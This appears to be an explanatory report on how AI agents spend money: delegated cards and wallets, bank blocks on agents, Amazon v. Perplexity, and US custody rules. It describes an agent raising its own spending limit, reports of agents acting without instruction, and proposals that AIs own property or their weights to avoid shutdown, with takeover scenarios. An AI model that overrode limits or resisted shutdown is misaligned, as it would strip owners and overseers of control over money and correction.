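Robinhood also launched a credit card for agents, which works differently. According to *Agentic Credit Card*, it is a virtual card attached to the customer's existing credit card. The agent can see its number, settings and transactions, but nothing else in the customer's Robinhood accounts. The customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. A customer who wants to allow $500 a week would need a monthly limit of about $2,167, which the agent could spend entirely on the first day. Because the card uses credit, there is also no balance to run out if the customer sets the limit too high.

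### Stolen keys, idle money and limits that move

Someone who steals a complete private key could empty the wallet within seconds, without further consent or a bank checking for odd payments. Supporters reply that a thief can take no more than the wallet holds, which might be only $500, and that splitting the key makes it harder to steal in full. A thief who steals only the agent's access to a signing service can make only the payments that the rules permit, and the wallet company can cut off that access. As with scoped tokens, these safeguards are more reassuring for a household than for a firm whose agent needs a large balance.

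Separate balances also tie up money. If the customer gave 40 agents $500 each, $20,000 would leave the main account. A company with 200 agents that each occasionally need $5,000 would have to set aside $1 million. If the agents together spent only $100,000 on a typical day, the other $900,000 would sit idle, which at 4 percent interest would cost the company $36,000 a year. With scoped tokens, all 200 agents could share one account and still have individual limits.

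The company could keep smaller balances and refill them automatically, but it would also need to limit the refills. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could spend $5,000, trigger a refill, and spend another $5,000.

A spending limit also fails if the agent can change it. Suppose an agent with its own account and a $500 limit runs on the customer's computer, where the browser is already signed in to the bank. A grocery order comes to $512, so the agent transfers another $12 to its account to finish the job. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it may tell the customer what it did, but the limit didn't stop it from spending more than $500.

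| Design | Who refuses a payment over the limit | Who could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid card or sub-account | The card issuer or bank | Anyone who can transfer money from the main account |
| Virtual card on a shared account | The card issuer | Anyone who can change the card's settings |
| Wallet with a split key or secure hardware | The signing service | Anyone who can change the service's rules |
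| Smart-contract account | The program on the blockchain | Anyone with the main key |
| x402 with no wallet rules | Nobody, until the balance runs out | Anyone who can add money to the wallet |

The agent should not be able to do anything in the last column. Robinhood puts its card settings in a phone app and says that only the customer controls the limit. That should work as long as the agent can't use the customer's phone or sign in as the customer.

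### Agents as owners

In all of these designs, a person or company owns the money. The owner could be the operator, which might buy the groceries with its own funds, rather than pooled customer money, and bill the customer afterwards. Software can't own the money under current law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) suggests that a limited expense allowance may be the most the law can reasonably offer an AI for now.

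Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to change. They think some AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their aim is to protect humans, and their argument does not require AIs to be conscious. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can carry out long, complex plans and replace human workers across much of the economy. It goes roughly like this:

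1. Companies will probably build AGI, and some of these systems will pursue goals that humans don't share.
2. Under current law, the company that owns such a system may shut it down or retrain it. The company has a strong incentive to do so, because any effort the system puts into its own goals is wasted from the company's point of view.
3. A system that can plan ahead would expect this, and would have reason to disempower humans first. Humans would expect that in turn, so each side has reason to attack.
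4. The two sides can't solve the problem by promising not to attack, since no court would be left to enforce the promise if either side broke it. A promise to treat AIs well isn't credible either, because keeping it would cost humans money.
5. They can make small trades, such as computing power for a new vaccine. Courts can enforce these, and both sides gain. Over time, continuing to trade becomes worth more than winning a war.
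6. Contracts are of little use to an AI if its owner can seize whatever it earns or destroy it at will. It therefore needs property rights and some right to sue as well.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the third step with a simple game. The humans' payoff comes first in each pair:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

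Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Trade changes each side's incentives because it can continue. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first.

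They leave out discounting, the usual assumption that people value future gains less than present ones. They say that including it would generally just require more trades. With these numbers, that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, and attacking would still yield more. The numbers are illustrative, and real trades might become more valuable over time, but the conclusion depends on both sides being very patient.

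The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will, even if AIs become better at every job. An AI that can do extremely valuable research loses a lot by spending time on server maintenance, so it may gain by paying humans to do the maintenance. They accept that this would fail if AIs had practically unlimited resources, or if humans and AIs needed the same scarce input, such as energy.

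The main objection is that property would make a dangerous AI more dangerous. The AI could trade peacefully for years, buy computers and influence, and attack once it no longer needed humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that rights could give AIs peaceful ways to get what they want, but that some rights could also make a takeover easier.

Salib and Goldstein answer that conflict with the systems they have in mind is nearly certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and could lose money if it improved its own abilities without human oversight. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves or a general right to privacy.

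This answer depends on the claim that conflict is otherwise nearly certain. If companies can keep their systems under control, giving those systems property adds a risk without removing a larger one. Salib and Goldstein consider today's AIs too weak to compete seriously with humans. They would still grant rights early, as a sign of good faith, but only once AIs could use those rights to their own benefit. They note that some can't yet, citing a chatbot that a customer reportedly talked into an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order. The argument is worth taking seriously for future systems, but it gives a household little reason to let its shopping agent own the $500.

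*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers it needs to run, and that nobody should be able to take them away. That would prevent a company from shutting down its own system, the threat Salib and Goldstein think would provoke a conflict, but it would also remove one of the main ways of stopping a dangerous AI.

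### A company run by agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose something more modest, an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would link it to its human owners.

A customer could set up an A-corp with $500 for household shopping. An AI manager would have the company's main key and could issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one for purchases of up to $100. If an agent used a valid token to buy a games console, the company would have to pay for it even if the agent had exceeded its instructions. The customer would normally lose no more than the $500, although courts could sometimes hold them responsible for more.

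The AI's control would still depend on the owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could close the company and take out all the money, but they think some owners might let successful AIs use some of it for the AIs' own goals. For most households, a prepaid card would do the same job more simply. An A-corp makes more sense for an agent that runs a business, signs contracts and might need to be sued.

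In Salib and Goldstein's game, peaceful trade counts as success however much the AIs end up owning, so the game leaves out another worry about the proposal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that humans could lose control of society little by little, without any attack, as AIs take over more of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. But voters would have to keep enough power to impose the taxes, and gradual disempowerment could take that power away too.

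## The case for leaving the final step to the bank and the customer

Many banks don't want an agent to sign in as the customer or to hold the customer's money. Under their approach, an agent could read the customer's $20,000 balance through a channel the bank has approved, notice that a $180 electricity bill is due on Friday, and recommend paying it. The customer would then open the bank's own app and make the payment.

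An agent with read-only access can't move money, even if a hidden instruction takes it over, though it could still leak what it reads or give bad advice. The bank continues to deal with a person it has already identified, under terms and fraud checks that it wrote for people. The drawback is that someone has to be there to complete each transaction.

### The blocks of October 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and several large US institutions announced restrictions on AI agents the following month. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) covers JPMorgan Chase, the largest of them. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) covers the two banks that followed, and *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) covers the brokerage Charles Schwab. The entries for Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo come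 from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios.

| Institution | Date in October | Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 | No outside agents logging in to customer accounts or acting on them | "Rogue agents" are too risky for clients and the bank |
| Bank of America | 14 | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits | Liability for payments that an AI authorizes is unsettled, and customers might be unable to trace their money |
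| Schwab | 15, and again on 28 | No unauthorized agents logging in for clients | Such logins are unsafe for clients and the firm |
| Citi | By 19 | No third-party agents logging in or carrying out transactions | To protect accounts and customer information |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 (Axios report) | A block on third-party agents, according to unnamed sources | Concern about what agents might do with a login, according to unnamed sources |
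| Wells Fargo | 22 (Axios report) | No specific block reported | Axios named it among banks trying to contain the risk |

These policies differ more than the word "block" suggests. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke of keeping outside agents out of the company, but his spokesperson described a narrower policy. The bank turns away agents that try to log in with a customer's banking credentials, but it supports data sharing the customer has authorized through open banking providers such as Plaid. Citi also allows read-only access through certain providers. Mills reported that most banks permit such access or are moving toward it, and that they already give it to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

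Schwab allows trading as well as reading. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told investors that some clients trade through language models, over connections where Schwab controls the sign-in, and that this use is growing. Those connections can't move money, so an agent could lose a client's money on a bad trade but couldn't wire it to a stranger. Schwab gives financial advisers who use Claude read-only access, through an MCP server.

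Bank of America said most directly that a human should approve money leaving an account. Taken literally, that would let an agent fill in a transfer for the customer to confirm. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened a service like this for investments in August. According to Hong, customers can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to place a trade, but the customer has to approve it, and the assistants can't make payments or withdrawals. Read-only access is stricter, because the customer has to set up each payment as well as approve it.

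### What the banks found in customer accounts

The CBS News report of agents inside customers' accounts drew on an article Mills published on October 22. She called the agents unauthorized, but usually the customer had willingly shared the login and only the bank hadn't agreed.

Her more alarming claim was that some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The claim rests on sources Axios did not name, and the article gives no number of accounts and reports no losses. The banks may not know whether an agent acted independently. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to work out whether a customer has authorized an agent at all. The bank also can't read the customer's instructions, which are in the chat with the operator. If a customer asked an agent to "sort out" an overdraft fee, the agent might reasonably phone the bank,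 and the bank might mistake the call for independent action.

The banks said much less on the record. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." That doesn't contradict the report that it had begun blocking agents, since a bank can block them as a precaution, and "rogue" may not include an agent using a password the customer gave it. A Chase spokesperson said only that customers shouldn't give anyone their usernames and passwords. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

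The only figures come from Schwab, where Wurster said that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster concluded that few clients want to hand their credentials to an agent. He may be right, but Schwab can count only the agents it recognizes.

There is good evidence that some customers share their logins with agents and that banks are trying to stop this, but much weaker evidence that agents are doing things in bank accounts that nobody asked for.

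### Amazon v. Perplexity

The banks' position depends on the claim that a customer's consent to an agent using their account doesn't oblige the bank to deal with that agent. Similarly, a gym can turn away someone who has borrowed a member's card with permission. The comparison is imperfect because a bank, unlike a gym, holds the customer's savings.

The main American test of this claim is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. On October 31, 2025, a lawyer for Amazon told Perplexity to stop "covertly" entering the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the following week and accused Perplexity of disguising automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

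Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity had the shoppers' permission but not Amazon's.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, seemed to favor Amazon. Users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins with another company. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that Facebook could still shut the company out, and that the company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter.

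On March 9, 2026, a district court accepted similar reasoning and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on August 4.

The appeals court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, without deciding whether a shopper's permission is enough. The finding rests on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the browser then makes its requests to Amazon from the shopper's computer. The judges treated the assistant as a tool the shopper used to enter Amazon's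 site.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an AI company could still be liable if its own servers communicated directly with the website. OpenAI and Meta run the computers that Dots and Muse browse from, so the decision gives them less reassurance than it gives Perplexity.

The ruling also puts shoppers in a more awkward position. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The judges were uneasy about a reading of the hacking law that could make people who use agents criminals, but a shopper who breaks Amazon's terms might still lose their account.

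MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the full Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider on September 10. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon now relies on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Facts about those servers could matter a great deal, since the August decision depended on what they did.

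Amazon began blocking the Muse agent on September 20, without waiting for the courts, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. It compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The August decision did not require Amazon to serve Perplexity's customers. A bank in the same position could probably still keep agents out with software and its terms, even if it couldn't sue the operator for hacking. So in practice an agent needs the account provider's cooperation as well as the customer's permission.

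### Approving every purchase

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, leaves the final step to the customer without involving the bank's website. The customer must approve each basket before any payment goes through. If the household agent put a $480 games console in the basket, the customer would see it before paying, whereas a weekly limit of $500 would let the purchase through.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that this safeguard will not last and shouldn't. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded an AI company, says an agent needing approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". She expects people to approve an instruction in advance and let the agent make the purchases that follow from it. OpenAI expects to move in this direction too.

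Her own example shows what people would give up. An agent with a $5,000 vacation budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. A customer who had to approve each booking would have a good chance of spotting the wrong weekend but might well miss the change to the bags, because customers only catch mistakes that they can see on the screen and bother to look for.

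Wagman would keep some approvals. A customer could tell the agent to buy "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and it would then buy groceries on its own but ask before booking a nonrefundable flight. This seems better than requiring approval whenever money leaves the account, which treats a carton of milk and a $15,000 transfer alike. But somebody has to identify the nonrefundable purchases reliably, and if the agent does it, the customer still has to trust its judgment.

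### What the banks stand to gain

Banks have another reason to keep agents away from deposits. Most people never get around to moving their money to accounts that pay more interest, but an agent could do it overnight. Albu reports that the average US checking account pays 0.1 percent, while an AI assistant could sweep idle cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent. The customer's $20,000 would earn $20 a year in the checking account and $660 to $1,000 in the higher-paying ones.

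JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to figures Albu takes from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. US lenders have warned regulators about the threat to deposits. Schwab's shares fell more than 6 percent in one session because investors feared Muse.

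According to FindLaw, Perplexity similarly accuses Amazon of worrying more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security. Amazon disputes this and says Perplexity's assistant would make shopping on its site worse.

The banks' restrictions could be sensible even though they are profitable. Bank of America has raised a real question about liability, and according to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. What the banks offer next will be one indication of their motives. If security is the main concern, a bank should be willing to let an agent prepare a transfer to a rival's savings account and have the customer approve it in the bank's app. A bank that allowed this for electricity bills but not for savings would have trouble justifying the difference on security grounds.

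The blocks could also make the problem harder to see. A bank has a fair chance of recognizing an agent that browses from an operator's data center. But a customer who finds Muse blocked could switch to an agent that runs in a browser on their own laptop, as Comet's does, and the bank would then see a familiar customer on a familiar device. This is a prediction, and Schwab's low numbers support it no more than they support Wurster's view that clients aren't interested. Still, the blocks plainly create an incentive to avoid being identified. Hong reports that Meta is building a protocol, called Poppy, that would let a personal agent identify itself to companies, but few operators will want to use it at a bank that turns away every agent it can identify.

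### How Europe replaced password sharing

European banks had a similar argument about earlier software. Payment and budgeting companies used to ask customers for their online banking passwords and sign in for them, a practice known as screen scraping. German banks' terms forbade customers from entering their security codes on such companies' sites. In 2016, Germany's competition authority found that these terms illegally restricted the banks' competitors and rejected the banks' defense that the terms were needed for security.

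The European Union then changed the rules with its second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018 and which Britain also adopted. A licensed company can read a customer's account, or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. Since the detailed security rules arrived in 2019, it has had to identify itself to the bank instead of posing as the customer. To pay a €180 electricity bill:

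1. The company sends the bank a payment request, along with a certificate that proves who it is.
2. The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee, usually in its own app.
3. The customer approves with a fingerprint or another strong check. The approval is good only for that amount and that payee.
4. The bank makes the payment. The company that started it never holds the money.

This is close to what American banks say they want, except that a European bank has much less freedom to refuse. It still controls the final check, but once a company has a license and the customer's agreement, the bank can't refuse it access without objective evidence that the access is unauthorized or fraudulent. The bank also has to report the refusal to its regulator.

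European experience also partly supports Wagman. Customers originally had to prove their identity to the bank every 90 days to keep sharing their data with other companies, and those companies complained that many customers dropped out at this step. In 2022, Britain ended the repeated bank check and let customers reconfirm with the company instead. The EU extended its period to 180 days in 2023. These checks covered only reading account data, however, and regulators may be slower to relax approvals for payments.

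Britain has gone further with variable recurring payments. The customer uses the bank's app to approve a maximum for each payment and another for each day, week, month or longer period, with an optional expiry date. The company can then start payments within those limits without asking again. If the household customer set limits of £150 an order and £500 a week, the bank would refuse a £160 order, and it would refuse a £60 order once the week's total had reached £450. The customer can cancel the arrangement at the bank.

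This is the kind of delegated spending that supporters of scoped tokens want, with the bank keeping the running total. It has some of the same gaps as scoped tokens. The limit applies to fixed weeks, counted either by the calendar or from the day the customer agreed, and the bank doesn't check what is in the basket.

Britain's competition regulator required the nine largest banks to offer these payments, but only required this for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. It left payments to shops to commercial agreements, so household customers have no general right to use the system for groceries. American banks fear that agents will sweep spare cash into better savings accounts, which British banks have had to allow since 2022.

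### The rules in the United States

American customers have weaker rights. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act entitles them to their own account data in electronic form. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would make banks share the data for free with companies the customer chose. Permission would last up to a year before the customer had to renew it.

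Banks sued, and the bureau began rewriting the rule in 2025. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 version until it finished the rewrite. One question in the rewrite is who counts as a customer's "representative" under the Act. The answer could determine whether an agent's operator has any right to the data. Without an enforceable rule, access depends largely on contracts between banks and data companies. Plaid, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay JPMorgan for access.

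Even the 2024 rule would mainly protect the ability to read account data. It would require banks to share the account details a company needs to set up a payment, but it wouldn't require them to accept a payment instruction from an agent. An American bank could comply and still insist that customers make every transfer themselves.

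## When access to an account counts as custody

Under US securities rules, a firm can have custody of a customer's money without ever holding it, if it has the power to withdraw it. Regulators have faced the question of when a person's access to an account counts as custody since 1962. Supporters of delegated credentials for AI agents stress that the money stays in the customer's own account, which makes delegated access sound safer than holding the funds, but under these rules that does not by itself rule out custody.

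The rules bind investment advisers and brokers. A company whose agent buys groceries is normally neither, so applying the rules to it is only an analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because advisers also have power over other people's accounts.

### The custody rule for investment advisers

An investment adviser is paid to advise on securities, such as shares and bonds, and often trades for its clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how advisers handle clients' assets through rule 206(4)-2, known as the custody rule. In that rule, the SEC (2011) defined custody as holding client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or having "any authority to obtain possession of them".

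The definition expressly includes a general power of attorney that lets the adviser withdraw a client's assets by instructing the bank or broker that keeps them. If the customer with $20,000 signed one, the adviser would immediately have custody of the full amount, even if it never withdrew any money. An adviser also has custody if it holds a role, such as trustee, that gives it legal ownership of the assets or access to them.

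The SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017) covers a 2010 question about an adviser who had a client's login to a pension account. The adviser has custody if the password lets it withdraw money or securities, or transfer them to an account that isn't in the client's name. So a pension password could give an adviser custody at one provider but not at another, depending on what each website allows. These answers are the staff's views, which the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved.

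Other answers in the same document depend on where the money can go. An adviser can move money between a client's own accounts without having custody if the client has named the accounts in writing and the sending bank or broker has a copy. It can also have money sent to the client's recorded address if it can't open accounts for the client or change the address without the client knowing. But the staff expects an adviser that can write checks on a client's account to follow the custody rule.

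### What an adviser with custody must do

First, a qualified custodian has to hold the assets. The custodian is usually a bank or a registered broker, though some futures firms and foreign financial institutions also qualify. It can keep a separate account for each client in that client's name. It can also pool clients' assets in an account in the adviser's name as agent or trustee, but that account must contain only clients' assets. An adviser with 100,000 clients who had each put in $500 could keep the $50 million together, but couldn't add its own money.

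Second, the adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter, showing the balance and every transaction. A dishonest adviser could invent figures in its own reports, but the client can check them against the custodian's statement.

Third, an independent accountant must check the assets once a year in a surprise examination. The accountant picks the date and varies it from year to year. If anything significant is missing, the accountant must tell the SEC within one business day. An adviser that acts as its own qualified custodian also needs an annual report on its internal controls.

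An adviser that can withdraw a client's money only to pay its own fee still has custody, but it doesn't need a surprise examination if an independent custodian keeps the assets.

### Trading without withdrawing

Limited trading authority lets an adviser decide what to buy and sell in a client's account but not withdraw anything from it. When the SEC amended the custody rule in 2003 to clarify which powers count as custody, it took the position that an adviser's authority to have trades carried out and settled is not custody.

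The reason is that most trades settle by delivery versus payment, in which the custodian releases the client's cash only when the securities arrive, and releases securities only when cash arrives. An adviser could use the whole $20,000 to buy shares in a failing airline, but the client would still own the shares. Some trades don't settle this way, and cash can leave the account before anything comes back. The SEC staff letter *Engaging on Non-DVP Custodial Practices and Digital Assets* (2019) invited views on how the custody rule should treat these trades.

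In 2023 the SEC proposed to count discretionary trading as custody even where the adviser could not take possession of the assets, according to Law360's *SEC's Proposed Custody Rule Changes And What They Mean*. The law firm Bressler objects, in *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back*, that the change would have relabeled the adviser's authority without altering it, and that the custodian would have gone on holding the assets. The SEC later withdrew the proposal and published a replacement on October 1, 2026. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reports that the replacement is meant to let advisers trade at their own discretion without triggering the custody requirements.

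Robinhood and Schwab have drawn much the same line for agents, which can trade there but can't send the money to somebody else.

### Brokers, customer cash and capital

Brokers usually hold their customers' assets, and rule 15c3-3 governs how. According to Free Writings' *SEC Staff Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody* (2025), the part on securities requires a broker to promptly obtain, and then keep, possession or control of all securities that customers have fully paid for, along with "excess margin" securities. Control includes keeping them somewhere that has no claim on them, such as a central depository.

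Excess margin arises when a customer has borrowed from the broker. Suppose the customer owns $20,000 of shares. If they owe nothing, the broker can't use any of the shares for its own borrowing. If they have borrowed $5,000, the broker can use shares worth up to 140 percent of the loan, or $7,000, and must keep the other $13,000 worth, the excess margin, in its possession or control.

The other main part of the rule covers cash. The broker adds up what it owes its customers, subtracts what they owe it, and puts at least the difference in a reserve account at a bank for the customers' exclusive benefit. A broker that owed customers $50 million and had lent them $30 million would set aside roughly $20 million, though the full formula has many more items. The broker can't spend that money on its own business, so the cash should still be there if the broker fails.

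A companion rule, 15c3-1, sets how much capital a broker needs. The minimum depends largely on what the firm handles:

| What the broker does | Minimum net capital |
|---|---|
| Carries customer accounts and holds their cash or securities | $250,000 |
| Introduces customers to a carrying firm, and receives securities but doesn't hold them | $50,000 |
| Passes on orders and never receives customers' assets | $5,000 |

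Net capital is roughly the part of a firm's own money that it could quickly turn into cash. Large carrying firms need far more than the minimum because the requirement grows with their business. The fifty-fold gap between the top and bottom rows is unrelated to the quality of a firm's trading decisions.

An operator whose agent only sends orders to Robinhood resembles the firm in the bottom row, and one that pools customers' money resembles the firm in the top row. The capital rule would apply to either operator only if its business made it a broker.

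### Who has the private key

On a blockchain, anyone who can sign for an account can take its assets. On December 17, 2025, SEC staff explained when a broker can treat itself as having physical possession of crypto asset securities, such as shares recorded on a blockchain. The broker must be able to access and transfer the securities, which typically means controlling the private keys, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Staff Issues Long-Awaited Crypto Asset Securities Guidance for Carrying Broker-Dealers*. In *No Longer Special*, a statement she made as an SEC commissioner, Peirce (2025) noted that the broker's procedures for protecting keys must also match industry best practice.

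The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the key-protection condition as requiring the broker to keep exclusive control. If so, a broker probably couldn't give a customer's agent a working copy of the key and still claim possession. The agent would have to ask the broker to sign, perhaps using a scoped token. The staff called the statement an interim step, and Latham & Watkins points out that the statement doesn't clarify how a broker can establish "control" instead of possession.

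The SEC's October 2026 proposal deals with advisers who hold keys. It followed a White House review that began on August 25, as The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* (2026) reported. The proposal would allow "self-custody" in limited circumstances. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) notes that the term here means an adviser keeping clients' assets, not people keeping their own. The proposal is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register.

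The conditions are strict. Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a critical article whose editor owns bitcoin, gives the fullest account of them. The adviser would have to:

- confirm in writing, at the start and every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available
- keep each client's assets at blockchain addresses that it uses for nobody else
- have two people authorize every transaction
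- get an outside accountant's report on its controls

By the SEC's estimate, self-custody would cost about $434,000 per adviser per year.

Under the two-person condition, an adviser could let an agent propose a crypto trade at three in the morning, but two employees would apparently have to approve it before it went through. That would remove much of the reason for using an agent that works all night.

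The proposal also treats an adviser as having self-custody even if it holds only part of a key. The operator of a split-key wallet might hold one share of three and be unable to move anything alone, yet an adviser in that position would have custody under the proposed definition. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, was more lenient in 2019 when it explained that a company that only adds a second signature to a customer's own wallet is not a money transmitter.

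The SEC considered letting the client hold a share of the key that every transfer would need. It recognized that this would reduce the risk of unauthorized transfers by the adviser, but worried that clients might lose their shares and that waiting for clients could slow trading. The proposal would instead forbid advisers to give key material to anyone outside the firm. The objection about speed seems weak for an agent that pays a few bills a month, though it would matter more for one that trades every minute.

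### Applying the test to agents

The test is whether the operator could take the user's money without the user's help. It has to apply to the operator because software can't hold legal duties and whoever runs the agent can usually tell it what to do.

| Arrangement | Could the operator take the money by itself? | Custody, by analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login | Yes, if the site lets a signed-in user pay anyone without a further check | Yes, of everything the login can move |
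| Scoped token | Not with a token to read or trade; to some extent with a token to pay | No for reading and trading, probably yes for paying |
| Funded account | Yes, if the agent can pay people from it; no, if it can only trade | At most, of the sum in the account |
| Pooled holding | It already has the money | Yes, of the whole pool |

A payment token to spend $500 a week on groceries looks like custody, because it resembles a small power to write checks and the custody rule has no minimum amount. The definition covers any arrangement that lets the adviser withdraw a client's money, and the staff's password answer covers transfers to accounts that aren't in the client's name, which would include a supermarket's. There is still a reasonable argument against custody, because an operator that can pay only supermarkets can't easily pay itself. ChatGPT Wallet doesn't appear to give OpenAI custody,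 since OpenAI shouldn't be able to complete a payment without the user.

So giving an agent its own balance may or may not count as custody, and the same is true of giving it credentials to a user's account. A shared login looks like custody even though it moves no money, while an agent that trades in its own Robinhood account can use the balance but can't withdraw it.

The custody rule would apply to some firms directly, not just by analogy. A registered adviser that ran an agent to manage clients' portfolios would be subject to it, no matter how much of the work the software did. An operator paid for recommendations about particular shares might also count as an adviser. But the rule covers only clients' funds and securities, and someone using an agent to buy groceries isn't an advisory client. State money-transmission laws would more likely apply to an operator that pooled shoppers' dollars.

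### Whether a shared login is custody in all but name

The argument that access counts as custody starts with the staff's answer about passwords. If the customer's bank lets anyone who is signed in add a payee and send money, an operator with the password or an open session can transfer the whole $20,000 out of the account. An adviser with the same access would have custody.

Operators can reply that their own rules forbid it, as OpenAI's do for dots. Investment advisers made a similar argument in 2017, after SEC staff warned them about inadvertent custody. Chapman's *The SEC provides new custody rule* describes how a client's agreement with a custodian may give the adviser broader access than the adviser's own contract with the client. The staff thought the broader agreement could give the adviser custody anyway. The Investment Adviser Association answered in its *IAA Joint Letter on the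 February 2017 SEC Guidance on Inadvertent Custody* that the client's contract with the adviser restricts what the adviser is authorized to do.

The staff partly relaxed its position in 2018. An adviser that has no copy of the custodian's agreement, and no reason to know what it permits, doesn't have to comply with the custody rule solely because of that agreement. The relief isn't available to an adviser that recommended or required the custodian. It would be of little use to an operator with a bank login, because even an operator that didn't choose the bank has reason to know that people use online banking to send money.

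The association still has a fair point about authority, since a customer who says "buy groceries" hasn't authorized a wire transfer. But the point does less to address the worry about theft, because an employee who wanted to steal, or a hacker who got into the operator's servers, would ignore the instruction and use whatever access the login gave.

A stronger reply is that many banks send a code to the customer's phone before they will pay someone new. If the code goes only to the customer, the operator can't finish such a transfer alone, so the login may fall outside the test. The protection disappears if the agent can read the customer's text messages or email, and it may not cover payments to people the customer has paid before.

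Some cases are harder because the agent's browser runs on the user's own computer. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet as the shopper's own tool when it applied the hacking law, even though Perplexity's servers send the browser instructions. A custody regulator might care less about which computer made the request than about whether Perplexity could have caused a transfer.

Calling a shared login custody would also change less than it seems, because the bank is already a qualified custodian and sends statements. The main addition would be the surprise examination, which would be hard to carry out. The bank's log would show every payment as the customer's own, so the accountant would have to ask customers which ones they had meant to make.

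The existing safeguards may also work less well with agents. Quarterly statements protect a client because the client receives them independently of the adviser, but an agent signed in as the customer may be able to change the email address they go to. The SEC's staff saw the same danger with advisers. An adviser can't rely on the staff's answer about sending money to a client's address if it can change that address without a notice going to the old one.

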